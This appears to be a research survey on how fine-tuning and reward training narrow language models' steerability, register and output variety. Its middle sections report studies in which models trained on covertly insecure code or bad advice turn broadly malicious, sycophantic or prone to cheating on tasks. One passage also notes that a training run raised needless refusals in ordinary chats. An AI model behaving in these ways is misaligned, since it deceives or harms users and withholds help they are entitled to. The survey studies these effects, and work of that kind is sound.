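The model's default position moved from 4.00 to 6.09, so training that included no written answers changed what the model argued in prose. When the prompt told the model to take the side opposite the trained one, its score for doing so fell from 6.28 to 4.89 near the end of training, then recovered slightly to 5.12. Instructions to take the trained side worked as well as before.

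A score of 4.89 is still on the requested side of neutral. At that point in training, the model could still write a lukewarm case for the opposing answer, even though it picked the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question, whichever side the prompt asked for. People mostly ask assistants for prose, so the fall from 6.28 to 5.12 is a better guide to practical harm than the fall from 88% to 0.9%.

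The effect of the KL penalty in the RLHF runs also differed between the two formats. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster as the penalty weakened. In prose, models trained with a fairly strong penalty were less steerable (4.31 at β = 10) than those trained with the weakest (5.38 at β = 1,000). These are the least reliable figures in the study, because about a third of the written answers at both settings were unusable. Still, they are evidence against a simple rule that a stronger penalty protects steerability.

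### Cannot or will not

A model that ignores an instruction may not recognize which answer the instruction calls for, or it may recognize it and give the other answer anyway. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues added a recognition test. They described a principle in the prompt, asked the model which of two answers fitted it better, and told the model that its own preference was irrelevant. As before, the model had to get both ends of the dimension right.

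Recognition fell from 76% to 11% as steerability fell. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. On a smaller number, the model recognized the right answer but didn't give it. The team concludes that when the model fails to follow an instruction, it usually also can't identify the answer the instruction calls for.

"Inability" may be too strong a word. A model that guessed at random would get both ends right on about 25% of questions, while a model that always picked the trained option would score zero. A score of 11% is below chance, which suggests that the trained preference also interfered with the recognition test. The model also argued for the opposing view in its written answers, which it could hardly have done if it had lost all grasp of that view.

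The team then tried to reverse the collapse by continuing SFT on the collapsed Llama models with recognition questions alone. The correct answers covered both ends of each dimension, and there were no steering prompts. After a few updates, recognition had risen to 94% and steerability to 95%, higher than before any of the training. The default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. In prose, the models followed instructions toward either side slightly better than the original model had (6.63 against 6.28), but their default moved only part of the way back, from 6.09 to 5.44.

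The quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the opposing answers hard for the model to produce without erasing what it knew about them. On half of the recognition questions, the right answer was the one the model had been trained against, so it had to read the principle and could no longer succeed by always choosing the same side. If that is why the repair worked, a developer might avoid the problem by including such questions from the start, though the team didn't test this.

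The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks. Seven of the twelve repaired models gave less than 20% of their probability to the two answer letters, so their scores compare two unlikely outputs. The other five gave the letters at least half, and their steerability still averaged 95%. One model largely lost its trained default, which fell to 35%, and another produced usable prose only 21% of the time. The team trained each configuration only once.

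A smaller replication on American survey questions weakens the evidence for a link between recognition and steering. The team trained models toward the majority views of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%, and left the default at 90%. Recognition training therefore worked in both settings, though the explanation for why it works fits only one of them well.

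### From values to style

These experiments measured positions and deliberately ignored style. Dierking and colleagues instructed the judge to rate the position taken, "not how well written, hedged or long the answer is". A model's score could therefore have moved from 4 to 6 with no change in register, or stayed the same while its prose became much more pompous. The results do show that one-sided training can spread from multiple choice to prose and from one subject to another, and that a model can have a fixed default and still be steerable. They can't be used to estimate how much training would leave a model unable to write a short, warm note on request.

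Style might well be more robust, because an instruction to write two lines is easier to interpret than one to prioritize group loyalty. Ordinary post-training also includes many requests about length and format, while these experiments trained on a single kind of question with a single kind of right answer. But released models do seem to lose some flexibility. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned ones were generally worse at adapting to unfamiliar patterns in the prompt. That comparison covers all of post-training at once, so it doesn't show whether one-sided rewards were responsible.

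The most direct evidence on style concerns punctuation. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve released models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid headings, bullet points, bold text and lists. The instruction removed that formatting completely in eleven models and almost completely in the twelfth. It didn't mention em dashes, and its effect on them varied by model. They fell from 9.09 to 0.19 per 1,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6, but only from 10.62 to 9.10 in GPT-4.1.

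Freeburg then repeated the test on four models with an explicit ban on em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped using them altogether, while the other two only used fewer. DeepSeek V3 went from 8.66 per 1,000 words to 1.57, and GPT-4.1 went from 11.51 to 3.86, close to the average of 3.23 in eight published essays by people. In longer essays of about 5,000 words, GPT-4.1 only halved its rate, from 14.03 to 6.97.

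The samples are small, usually ten essays per model and condition. Freeburg also had no access to earlier versions of the commercial models, so the study can't show that rewards caused the habit. Freeburg suggests that the dashes come from training on web text full of formatting marks and that post-training amplifies or suppresses them. A comparison was possible in only one family, Llama 3.1, where the base model produced four em dashes in about 8,000 words and the post-trained model produced none.

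A general request for plain prose reduced GPT-4.1's em dash rate by 14%, while a request that named em dashes reduced it by two thirds. Em dashes are easy to name, but a reader who finds a condolence note cold and can't say which words make it so can only give a general instruction.

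## Experiments that change the subject

In everyday use, the subject of a request changes far more often than the system prompt. Researchers have mostly used harmful traits to study how behavior spreads from one subject to another, since a judge can recognize dangerous advice on almost any topic. They have found that these traits can spread widely and that the amount of spread follows a fairly regular pattern, but few researchers measured how the answers were written.

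### Emergent misalignment

This research began when Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o to put security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests asked for the flawed code for a security course, so it didn't come from the code alone. The persona account predicts this, because someone who writes flawed code for a lesson shows no malice.

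The size of the effect depends on the questions and on the model. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models, comparing copies trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. It reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs.

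A difference in style can also look like a change of character. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once. Most of this apparent recovery was an artifact of the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Harmless training answers can also have wide effects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on economics questions with defensible answers that leaned left or right. The model's views shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and Graham and colleagues report that 200 dry questions were enough to cause this. They trained models to take sides, however, so the study doesn't show that trained neutrality would spread too.

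The models that learned archaic bird names come closer to a change of register. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues report that such a model also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They offer an explanation but call it post hoc, and they distinguish it from being able to predict what a new dataset will do.

### Characters inside the model

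Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained separate copies of the model, each on wrong advice about a single subject such as health, law or car maintenance, and each copy became broadly misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after training. The autoencoder breaks this activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text.

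The team identified the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which Marks and colleagues cite in support of their persona selection model, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment.

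Several of the other nine features correspond to ways of writing, including satire, understatement and scathing reviews. Copies trained on cartoonishly wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers to unrelated questions than copies trained on subtly wrong advice, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. The style of the training answers therefore seems to have carried over to unrelated questions along with their wrongness, although this comparison used only one training run per dataset.

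Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that favored inaccurate answers on one subject. The model became misaligned on other subjects too, even though the rewards were only numbers and gave it no malicious examples to imitate. The researchers take this as a sign that the training drew on a representation the model already had.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested that idea on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model read the same answers twice, once under a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once under a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four subjects, Nadaf summarized this difference as a subspace, a set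 of four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activity. Subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while removing the shared part of these subspaces from its activity at every step. Afterward, 0.0% of its answers were broadly misaligned, compared with 27.7% after ordinary training and 27.5% when Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same size. Nadaf also added the shared part to a model that had not been trained on the bad advice. At the highest strength that left the answers coherent, 45.4% of them were misaligned.

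These results all come from a single model, but they are good evidence that it had a general representation of a reckless speaker before the harmful training began. They don't show that a developer can keep a trained behavior while stopping it from generalizing, because removing the subspace during training also kept the model from learning to give the bad advice. Its score on that behavior fell from 0.902 to zero. Removing the subspace after ordinary training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

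### Why training favors the general solution

A model could learn to give bad medical advice and remain sensible about everything else. But in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues report that training more easily reaches a broad solution, in which the model becomes misaligned in general. Nadaf suggests that an existing persona subspace explains why. Wang and colleagues give a similar account, in which strengthening a malicious character makes the wrong medical answers more likely, which is all the training requires, but also strengthens the character's other habits.

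In the two-number model from the discussion of theory, training raised the general number and the medical number equally, so when 73% of medical answers were exhaustive, 27% of other answers were too. Suppose the language model already has a well-developed exhaustive character, so that each unit of the general number affects the answers twice as much as a unit of the medical number. Ordinary training takes larger steps on whatever improves the reward faster, so the general number also moves twice as far. It then contributes four times as much as the medical number (2 × 2), and by the time 73% of medical answers are exhaustive, 55% of the others are too.

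In this example, training mostly misses the narrow solution because changing the general number is a faster way to improve. On this view, traits are most likely to spread when the model already has a strong, general representation of them from pre-training.

### A line between two subjects

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trait spreads as a model learns it more thoroughly. They used five open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others. They fine-tuned the models on unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They varied the learning rate (the size of each training step) from a hundred-millionth to a hundredth, and for one model also varied settings such as the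 amount of data and the number of passes through it.

For each trained model, they recorded how often the trait appeared on the subject of its training and how often it appeared on another subject. The two rates approximately followed this relation:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The slope β measures how quickly the trait grows on the new subject as the model learns it on the trained one. The intercept α determines the rate on the new subject when the rate on the trained subject is 50%.

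For each pair of subjects, the different models mostly fell along a single line, though the line differed from pair to pair. In all 14 pairs in the main results, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). From medical to do-it-yourself (DIY) advice, it accounted for 97%.

For that pair, Mukherjee and colleagues found slopes between about 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the judge, so 0.6 is a reasonable value for a worked example. The example assumes that a model giving unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions also gives them to 30% of DIY questions, which makes the intercept α equal to −0.52. If further training raises the medical rate to 90%, Φ⁻¹ of that rate is 1.28, and 0.6 × 1.28 − 0.52 is about 0.25. Converting back gives a predicted DIY rate of 60%.

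Such predictions are rough. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the lines to four models and used them to predict the fifth, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. For unsafe advice, the median R² in these tests was 0.67, well below the figures for the pooled lines, and in 7 of the 50 tests the line did worse than guessing the fifth model's average. For sycophancy, the median R² was 0.94. OLMo 3 was an outlier in one pair of subjects, extreme sports and medicine, where its slope was 0.16 and the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

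The behavior that spread was also mostly careless rather than malicious. Mukherjee and colleagues graded about 547,000 medical and DIY answers, classifying 25.4% as unsafe by their own criteria but only 4.3% as misaligned by the stricter rubric from the original emergent misalignment study. Under the stricter rubric, the rates on the two subjects were much lower but still roughly linearly related.

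### Why the usual settings don't help

A developer might try gentler training to keep a trained behavior from spreading to other subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues tested weight decay, which pulls a model's weights toward zero during training, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits weight changes to patterns that take far fewer numbers to describe. In the larger Qwen model, neither changed the slope for any pair of subjects by more than 0.13. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mainly moved a model along its line. In the worked example, a lower learning rate could reduce unsafe DIY answers from 60% to 30%, but only by also reducing the trained behavior from 90% to 50%.

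The two-number model behaves the same way, which may help explain the result. Training raises the general and medical numbers in a fixed ratio. Taking larger steps or more steps moves both numbers further, and weight decay pulls both back in proportion, so none of these settings changes the ratio. The results fall on a straight line when plotted in log-odds, which behave much like probits at moderate rates. The line's slope is 0.5 when the two numbers have equal effects and 0.8 when the general number has twice the effect. LoRA has no counterpart in such a small model, though it still changed every layer in these experiments. The comparison also doesn't explain why Qwen and Llama share nearly the same line.

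Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to contradict the claim that a narrow lesson spreads to other behavior as the model learns it. They saved their models every few steps and looked for the last version that showed no statistically significant increase in misalignment over its counterpart trained on secure code. In the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, these versions had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding task. One DeepSeek model reached that level after 8 of 40 steps. Stopping early would therefore have prevented most of the harm with little loss of performance on the coding task.

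The two findings may be compatible, because a trait that starts very rare can follow the line for a long time before anyone notices it. With the same slope of 0.6 but an assumed intercept of −2.5, the rate on the new subject would be 0.6% when the trained rate was 50%, 4% when it was 90% and 13% when it was 99%. In ordinary percentages, the trait would seem to appear late. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested a larger change of subject, from code to unfinished sentences about matters such as betrayal, while Mukherjee and colleagues went from one kind of advice to another. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on medical data and tested them for untruthfulness, early stopping avoided the problem in only 67% of cases.

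### Training only the later layers

The choice of which layers to train did change the slope for unsafe advice. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers. From medical to DIY advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects.

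A lower slope doesn't always mean less spread. If both lines had the intercept from the worked example, a model that gave unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions would give them to about 61% of DIY questions after training in the early layers and 48% after training in the late ones. But if the medical rate were 10%, the DIY rates would be 9% and 16%, so unsafe answers would spread more after late-layer training.

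Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also matched runs whose rates on the trained subject were within two percentage points of each other. Across all the matched comparisons, late training lowered the rate on the new subject by a median of only 2 points. It made almost no difference when the model had learned the trait weakly, but where at least half of the answers on the trained subject were unsafe, the median reduction was 28 points and late training produced the lower rate in 94% of comparisons.

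It also doesn't extend to sycophancy. Sycophancy was about as common on the new subject as on the trained one, whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained, so a model that flattered users on 80% of legal questions would also flatter them on about 80% of sports questions. The team suggests that sycophancy spreads more easily than unsafe advice. The form of the questions may be part of the reason. In one sample training prompt, a user named Jason states a belief about a legal letter, and in another, a user named David states a belief about insulin. If the test questions have the same form, a model can learn to agree with any sentence of that kind, and changing the subject barely changes the context.

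Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why the depth of the trained layers matters. They also tried adding an "unsafe" direction to the model's activations without changing its weights. This worked best in the middle layers, and the slopes showed no consistent trend with depth.

### When good conduct spreads

If bad training in one subject can change a model's behavior in all the others, good training might too. Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on correct health advice almost eliminated the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested this at OpenAI on a larger scale, using rewards.

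A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one model's reinforcement learning, 5% of the training used these conversations and the rest used a standard mixture of tasks. A comparison model was trained only on the standard mixture, with the same amount of computing power.

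The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of deception, cheating on tasks, safety and health, which other researchers had built independently of the training data. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

In another run, the special 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly. Some of these evaluations were unrelated to health. For example, on coding tasks with no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. It also did better at avoiding deception in its written reasoning, but its gain on a general test of misalignment was small enough to be chance.

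In the most useful control, Jagadeesh and colleagues changed only the reward. They trained a model on the same conversations from all the fields but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Because the conversations were the same, the difference came from the scoring rule, which meets the standard set at the start for blaming an evaluation. This is probably the best evidence so far that a rewarded trait can spread between subjects in a large commercial model, even when 95% of the training is about other things.

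Training also made the model harder to steer toward bad advice, but no less responsive to prompts for good advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues placed a prompt describing a harmful medical adviser before questions on health and mental health. The comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt describing a careful, helpful adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09.

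That doesn't settle whether the model could still change its style on request. The helpful prompt called for more of what training had already rewarded, while a request for two informal lines might call for less. A general instruction-following test showed no decline, but it was too imprecise to rule out a small one.

Jagadeesh and colleagues found one change in ordinary conversation, a rise in refusals from 1.5% to 2.7%. On the alignment evaluations, where a refusal is sometimes the right answer, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. Refusals don't account for the overall improvement, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only questions that both models had answered. But the rise in everyday chats suggests that the model also became more cautious in some conversations where caution wasn't needed.

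### From conduct to style

The OpenAI study measured conduct and reports no results for length, formality, warmth or layout. A model could become more honest on every subject and still write a good condolence note, or it could learn from the same rewards to explain its uncertainty at length, even in the note. OpenAI has reason to check, because it uses health data at several stages of training its released models, according to Jagadeesh and colleagues.

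Some evidence suggests that style could spread more easily than conduct. Nadaf also made subspaces for differences of style, such as formal versus casual, and found that their overlap across subjects was 0.801, compared with 0.513 for the difference between reckless and cautious speakers. Formality evidently changes the model's activity in much the same way in medicine and in code. If training on formal medical answers strengthens that shared direction, other answers should become more formal too. But the overlap shows only how the model responds to descriptions of a style, and Nadaf didn't train a model on a style to test whether it spread.

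Style may also change earlier in training than alignment does. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch, who found that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behavior during harmful training and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. If this order is typical, a developer who stops training just before misalignment appears will be too late to prevent a change in style.

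In the most direct test of register, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained small open models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers, then gave them questions from a cooking forum. One cook asked whether the chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey were there for flavor. The base model answered that they flavor the gravy. After SFT and DPO on the engineering data, the model answered that they soak up the fat and help keep it in the pan, because fat on the oven floor can smoke, flare up and start a fire. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* describes this as an engineering persona that treats cooking as a physical process.

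Two judges compared the models' answers with a person's to measure the effect. The first chose the more helpful answer, and the second also penalized answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum. Under the second judge, the engineering-trained model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. A model fine-tuned only on cooking answers lost almost as much, falling from 64.9% to 61.5%, so much of the drop may reflect a stricter judge rather than the borrowed register. The turkey answer shows how a register can spread to another subject, but the scores don't establish how common this is.

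The same study also contains a case where register didn't spread this way. A model trained on summaries of Reddit posts then summarized news articles, and in three examples it used a different voice for each: direct advice on food trends, a warm account of a Greek island and a factual comparison for a football story. Three examples are very few, but they suggest that training on one kind of text doesn't always make a model write another kind in a single style.

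A researcher could measure this properly with Mukherjee and colleagues' method, by training several models on exhaustive medical answers, to different degrees, and counting how often each gave exhaustive answers to medical questions, requests for recipes and requests for condolence notes. The slope would show how much exhaustive answers to the other requests increased as exhaustive medical answers did. If it were close to 1, as it is for sycophancy, training only the later layers would probably offer little protection. If it were closer to the slopes for unsafe advice, doing so would be worth trying. The OpenAI models would allow an even better comparison, because two of them differ only in what the reward favored, but nobody outside the company can prompt them.

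## Measurements of lost variety and flattened register

An assistant can stop adding grief advice to condolence notes and still write the same note every time. To measure this kind of narrowing, researchers collect many answers to one request and compare them with each other, or compare many of a model's texts with texts written by people. The results depend a good deal on which differences they count.

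### Wording, meaning and position

"I'm so sorry for your loss" and "Please accept my deepest condolences" share no words but mean the same thing. "I'll walk your dog on Friday" and "I'll cook your dinner on Friday" share four of their six words but offer different kinds of help. A measure based on wording gives the first pair a higher variety score, while one based on meaning gives the second pair a higher score.

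Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used both kinds. For wording, they counted the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in a set of answers, with a correction for length, because longer texts contain more sequences. For meaning, they used embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared every pair of answers and calculated:

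embedding diversity = 1 − average cosine between the answers' embeddings

The result is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and close to 1 when they are unrelated.

An average distance of 0.12 is hard to picture, so the team also reported the Vendi score, which converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It starts with a table of the cosines between all the answers, divided by the number of answers. The table's eigenvalues (λ) add up to 1 and describe how evenly the answers spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

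Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Sixteen identical notes score 1, and sixteen completely unrelated ones score 16. Eight copies of one note and eight of an unrelated one score 2. Fifteen copies of one note and a single unrelated one score only about 1.26, so a very rare answer adds little to the score.

Two essays on whether to buy a house can have similar embeddings but reach opposite conclusions. To detect this, Karouzos and colleagues had another model estimate, for each pair of answers, the probability that one implies the other and the probability that they contradict each other. The diversity score is 1 minus the average of the first probability minus the second. It is near 0 if the answers imply one another, near 1 if they are logically independent, and above 1 if contradictions predominate.

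A set of notes could do well on all these measures, with a different memory of the dead man in each, and still read like letters from a hospital. For register, linguists often use a method that Douglas Biber published in 1988. Biber counted 67 features, such as past-tense verbs and nouns made from verbs, in texts from 23 registers, then used factor analysis to find features that tend to occur together. This produced six dimensions:

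| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, as in conversation | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Dependent on the situation | Explicit about what it refers to |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Tightly integrated |

Stories, for example, score high on the second dimension because they combine past-tense verbs with third-person pronouns, and legal contracts contain few of either.

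### Where OLMo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, taken at different stages of training, on 15 tasks that included arithmetic, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions of value. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, with about 500 prompts for most tasks. The table shows the share of the base model's embedding diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

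| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | 93% |

Think, the reasoning version, lost 62% of its diversity during SFT, before any training on preferences or rewards. In that stage it learned to imitate about 2.3 million examples by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct learned to imitate 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources and ended the stage with 38% less diversity than the base model.

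Narrow imitation data can therefore reduce variety, an effect people often blame on rewards. If two source models work through every sum in much the same way, a model that imitates them well will too. As with sycophancy, the habit may still have begun with a reward, since DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, though, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. Instruct's examples restored some variety, which is good evidence that imitation can widen a model's range as well as narrow it. But nobody trained two copies of the base model, one on examples from few sources and one on examples from many, with everything else equal, so the number of sources is only a likely explanation.

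DPO reduced variety by 23 percentage points in Instruct but only 4 in Think, probably because Think had little variety left to lose. This dependence on the previous stage may be one reason why some earlier studies attributed the loss of variety to SFT and others to DPO or the reward stage.

The 93% figure for RL-Zero is surprising given the theory, since this training used no KL penalty, but the rewards had changed the model very little. The RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61% of grade-school arithmetic problems right on the first attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge comparing their stories with the base model's preferred each about half the time. The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety mainly because they hadn't learned much, so the result doesn't rule out rewards as a cause of lost variety. It also doesn't show what would happen if a developer rewarded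 stories heavily enough to improve them.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. If a model gives sixteen different answers to a sum, at least fifteen are wrong. The team therefore separated the loss of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones. Suppose that training lowers the diversity of all answers from 0.20 to 0.10 and the diversity of correct answers from 0.15 to 0.09. Diversity falls by 0.10 overall but by 0.06 among correct answers, so the removal of wrong answers accounts for the other 0.04, or 40% of the loss.

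By this calculation, the removal of wrong answers explained about 17% of the loss of variety on a test of following format instructions, 36% to 43% in mathematics, more than 90% on one programming test and about 38% on another, MBPP. The paper's text attributes the 38% to narrowing among correct answers, but its detailed scores imply that it came from removing wrong ones. The method can't be applied to stories or condolence notes, which have no correct answer.

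When a model's correct answers become less varied, voting also helps less. Voting means taking the most common of 16 answers, which helps only if the model doesn't repeat the same mistake each time. Two versions of OLMo 3 each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. Voting raised the score by 15 points for the version with more varied correct answers and by 7 points for the other.

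The gap between variety in wording and variety in meaning was clearest in stories. From the base model to the final Think model, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Part of the rise in the wording score may reflect less repetition within each story, since base models often repeat themselves. A developer who tracked only distinct word sequences would have concluded that the stories had become far more varied. A judge model preferred the trained model's stories in 97% of comparisons, so a quality test would not have revealed the loss of variety either.

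On contested questions from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with models about values, the final Think and Instruct versions both lost 78% of their embedding diversity. Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, scoring 1.04 against the base model's 1.09, while Instruct's score fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think was offering several legitimate views or being inconsistent.

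They also made Think answer without reasoning first, to test whether the reasoning was restricting its answers. They report that this never restored variety and conclude that the loss is in the weights. That is right for most tasks, but their variety score for news summaries rose from 0.09 to 0.22, not far below the base model's 0.28. This was hardly a useful recovery, because the summaries also got much worse, winning 50% of comparisons with reference summaries instead of 98%.

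### Register against human writing

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested how well models keep to a register. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts written by people, had them continue in the same style, and compared each continuation with the writer's own on Biber's dimensions. The second parts of the English texts by people were also more informational than the first. The researchers therefore divided each model's average shift by the standard error of the difference between the writers' two parts.

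Most models shifted in the same directions. Their English continuations were more informational than the original authors', more explicit about what they referred to, and less abstract. The shift toward explicit reference was the most consistent and often very large. The models imitated narrative style fairly well. Czech texts shifted much more than English ones. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, had no systematic effect.

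Base models often stayed closer to the style of the human texts than models with post-training. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best in English, with an overall shift about as large as the difference between two parts of the same human text. The tuned version failed completely on some texts, where its continuations scored nearly the same on two dimensions whatever the original was like. A narrow set of evaluations might cause this kind of collapse into one register, but the study compares only the beginning and end of post-training.

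A comparison of two GPT-3.5 versions by Milička and colleagues suggests that humor, mystery and romance are more at risk than journalism and academic writing. On the first two dimensions, journalism and academic writing scored about the same in the chat version as in a version that simply continues text, while the other three registers shifted. Both versions had been through RLHF, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of RLHF as a whole. But it fits the idea that training toward an informative assistant does least harm to writing that is already informative.

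Part of the assistant's register comes from its system prompt. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt that ChatGPT used at the time, its style shifted substantially in every kind of text and became more like GPT-4's than like its own style under a short prompt. A study of the finished product alone therefore can't separate the effects of training from those of the prompt.

Continuing a text is a fairly easy test, because the opening supplies a sample of the style. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) instead described a situation to seven open models and had them write a text to suit it. They compared the distributions of Biber's 67 features in the models' texts and in human texts across spoken conversation, research papers, how-to articles, amateur fiction and news. In every register, every model's texts differed more from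 the human texts than two samples of human texts differed from each other. Giving the models up to three human-written examples usually helped only a little.

The models shared some traits across registers, such as longer words, but none was the most human-like in every register, and the rankings didn't follow model size. The two Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and how-to articles.

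Nieth and colleagues added up the variances of the 67 features in each register and found that the models varied less than people in most cases. The exceptions were spoken conversation, where the models varied more, and research papers, where two models matched people. Too much variety can also be unnatural. A model that wrote half of its conversations like interviews and half like scenes from a play could easily vary more than real conversations do without resembling them. A developer who rewarded only variety could make such a model worse.

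Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disputes the view that post-training is responsible for the assistant's style. For 24 features, including headers, bullet points and phrases such as "delve into", Mahapatra divided their frequency in models' answers by their frequency in large collections of text. Headers and lists were far more common in instruction-tuned models' answers than in the collections. But in four pairs of base and tuned models, the average ratio didn't differ significantly between base and tuned, and Mahapatra concludes that alignment training neither creates nor worsens the effect.

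The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The average rose in three of the four pairs, from 8 to 105 times the normal frequency in OLMo-1B and from 4 to 11 times in the smaller Llama model. With only 24 features whose frequencies vary widely, a test can easily miss differences of that size. Mahapatra's other explanation deserves more attention. People mostly ask assistants to explain things, and explanations contain more headers and lists than the web as a whole. A comparison with general web text therefore exaggerates how far a model's style has moved. Milička and Nieth avoid this problem by comparing model output with the same kind of text.

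### Flatter stories

Fiction is a useful test because readers expect it to vary, both within a story and between authors. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cut human stories at several points and had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them at four stages of its training. The stories were 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 that recruited writers wrote from prompts in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The table compares the original endings with the model's for the *New Yorker* stories.

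| Measure | Authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Variance of style across stories (authors = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |

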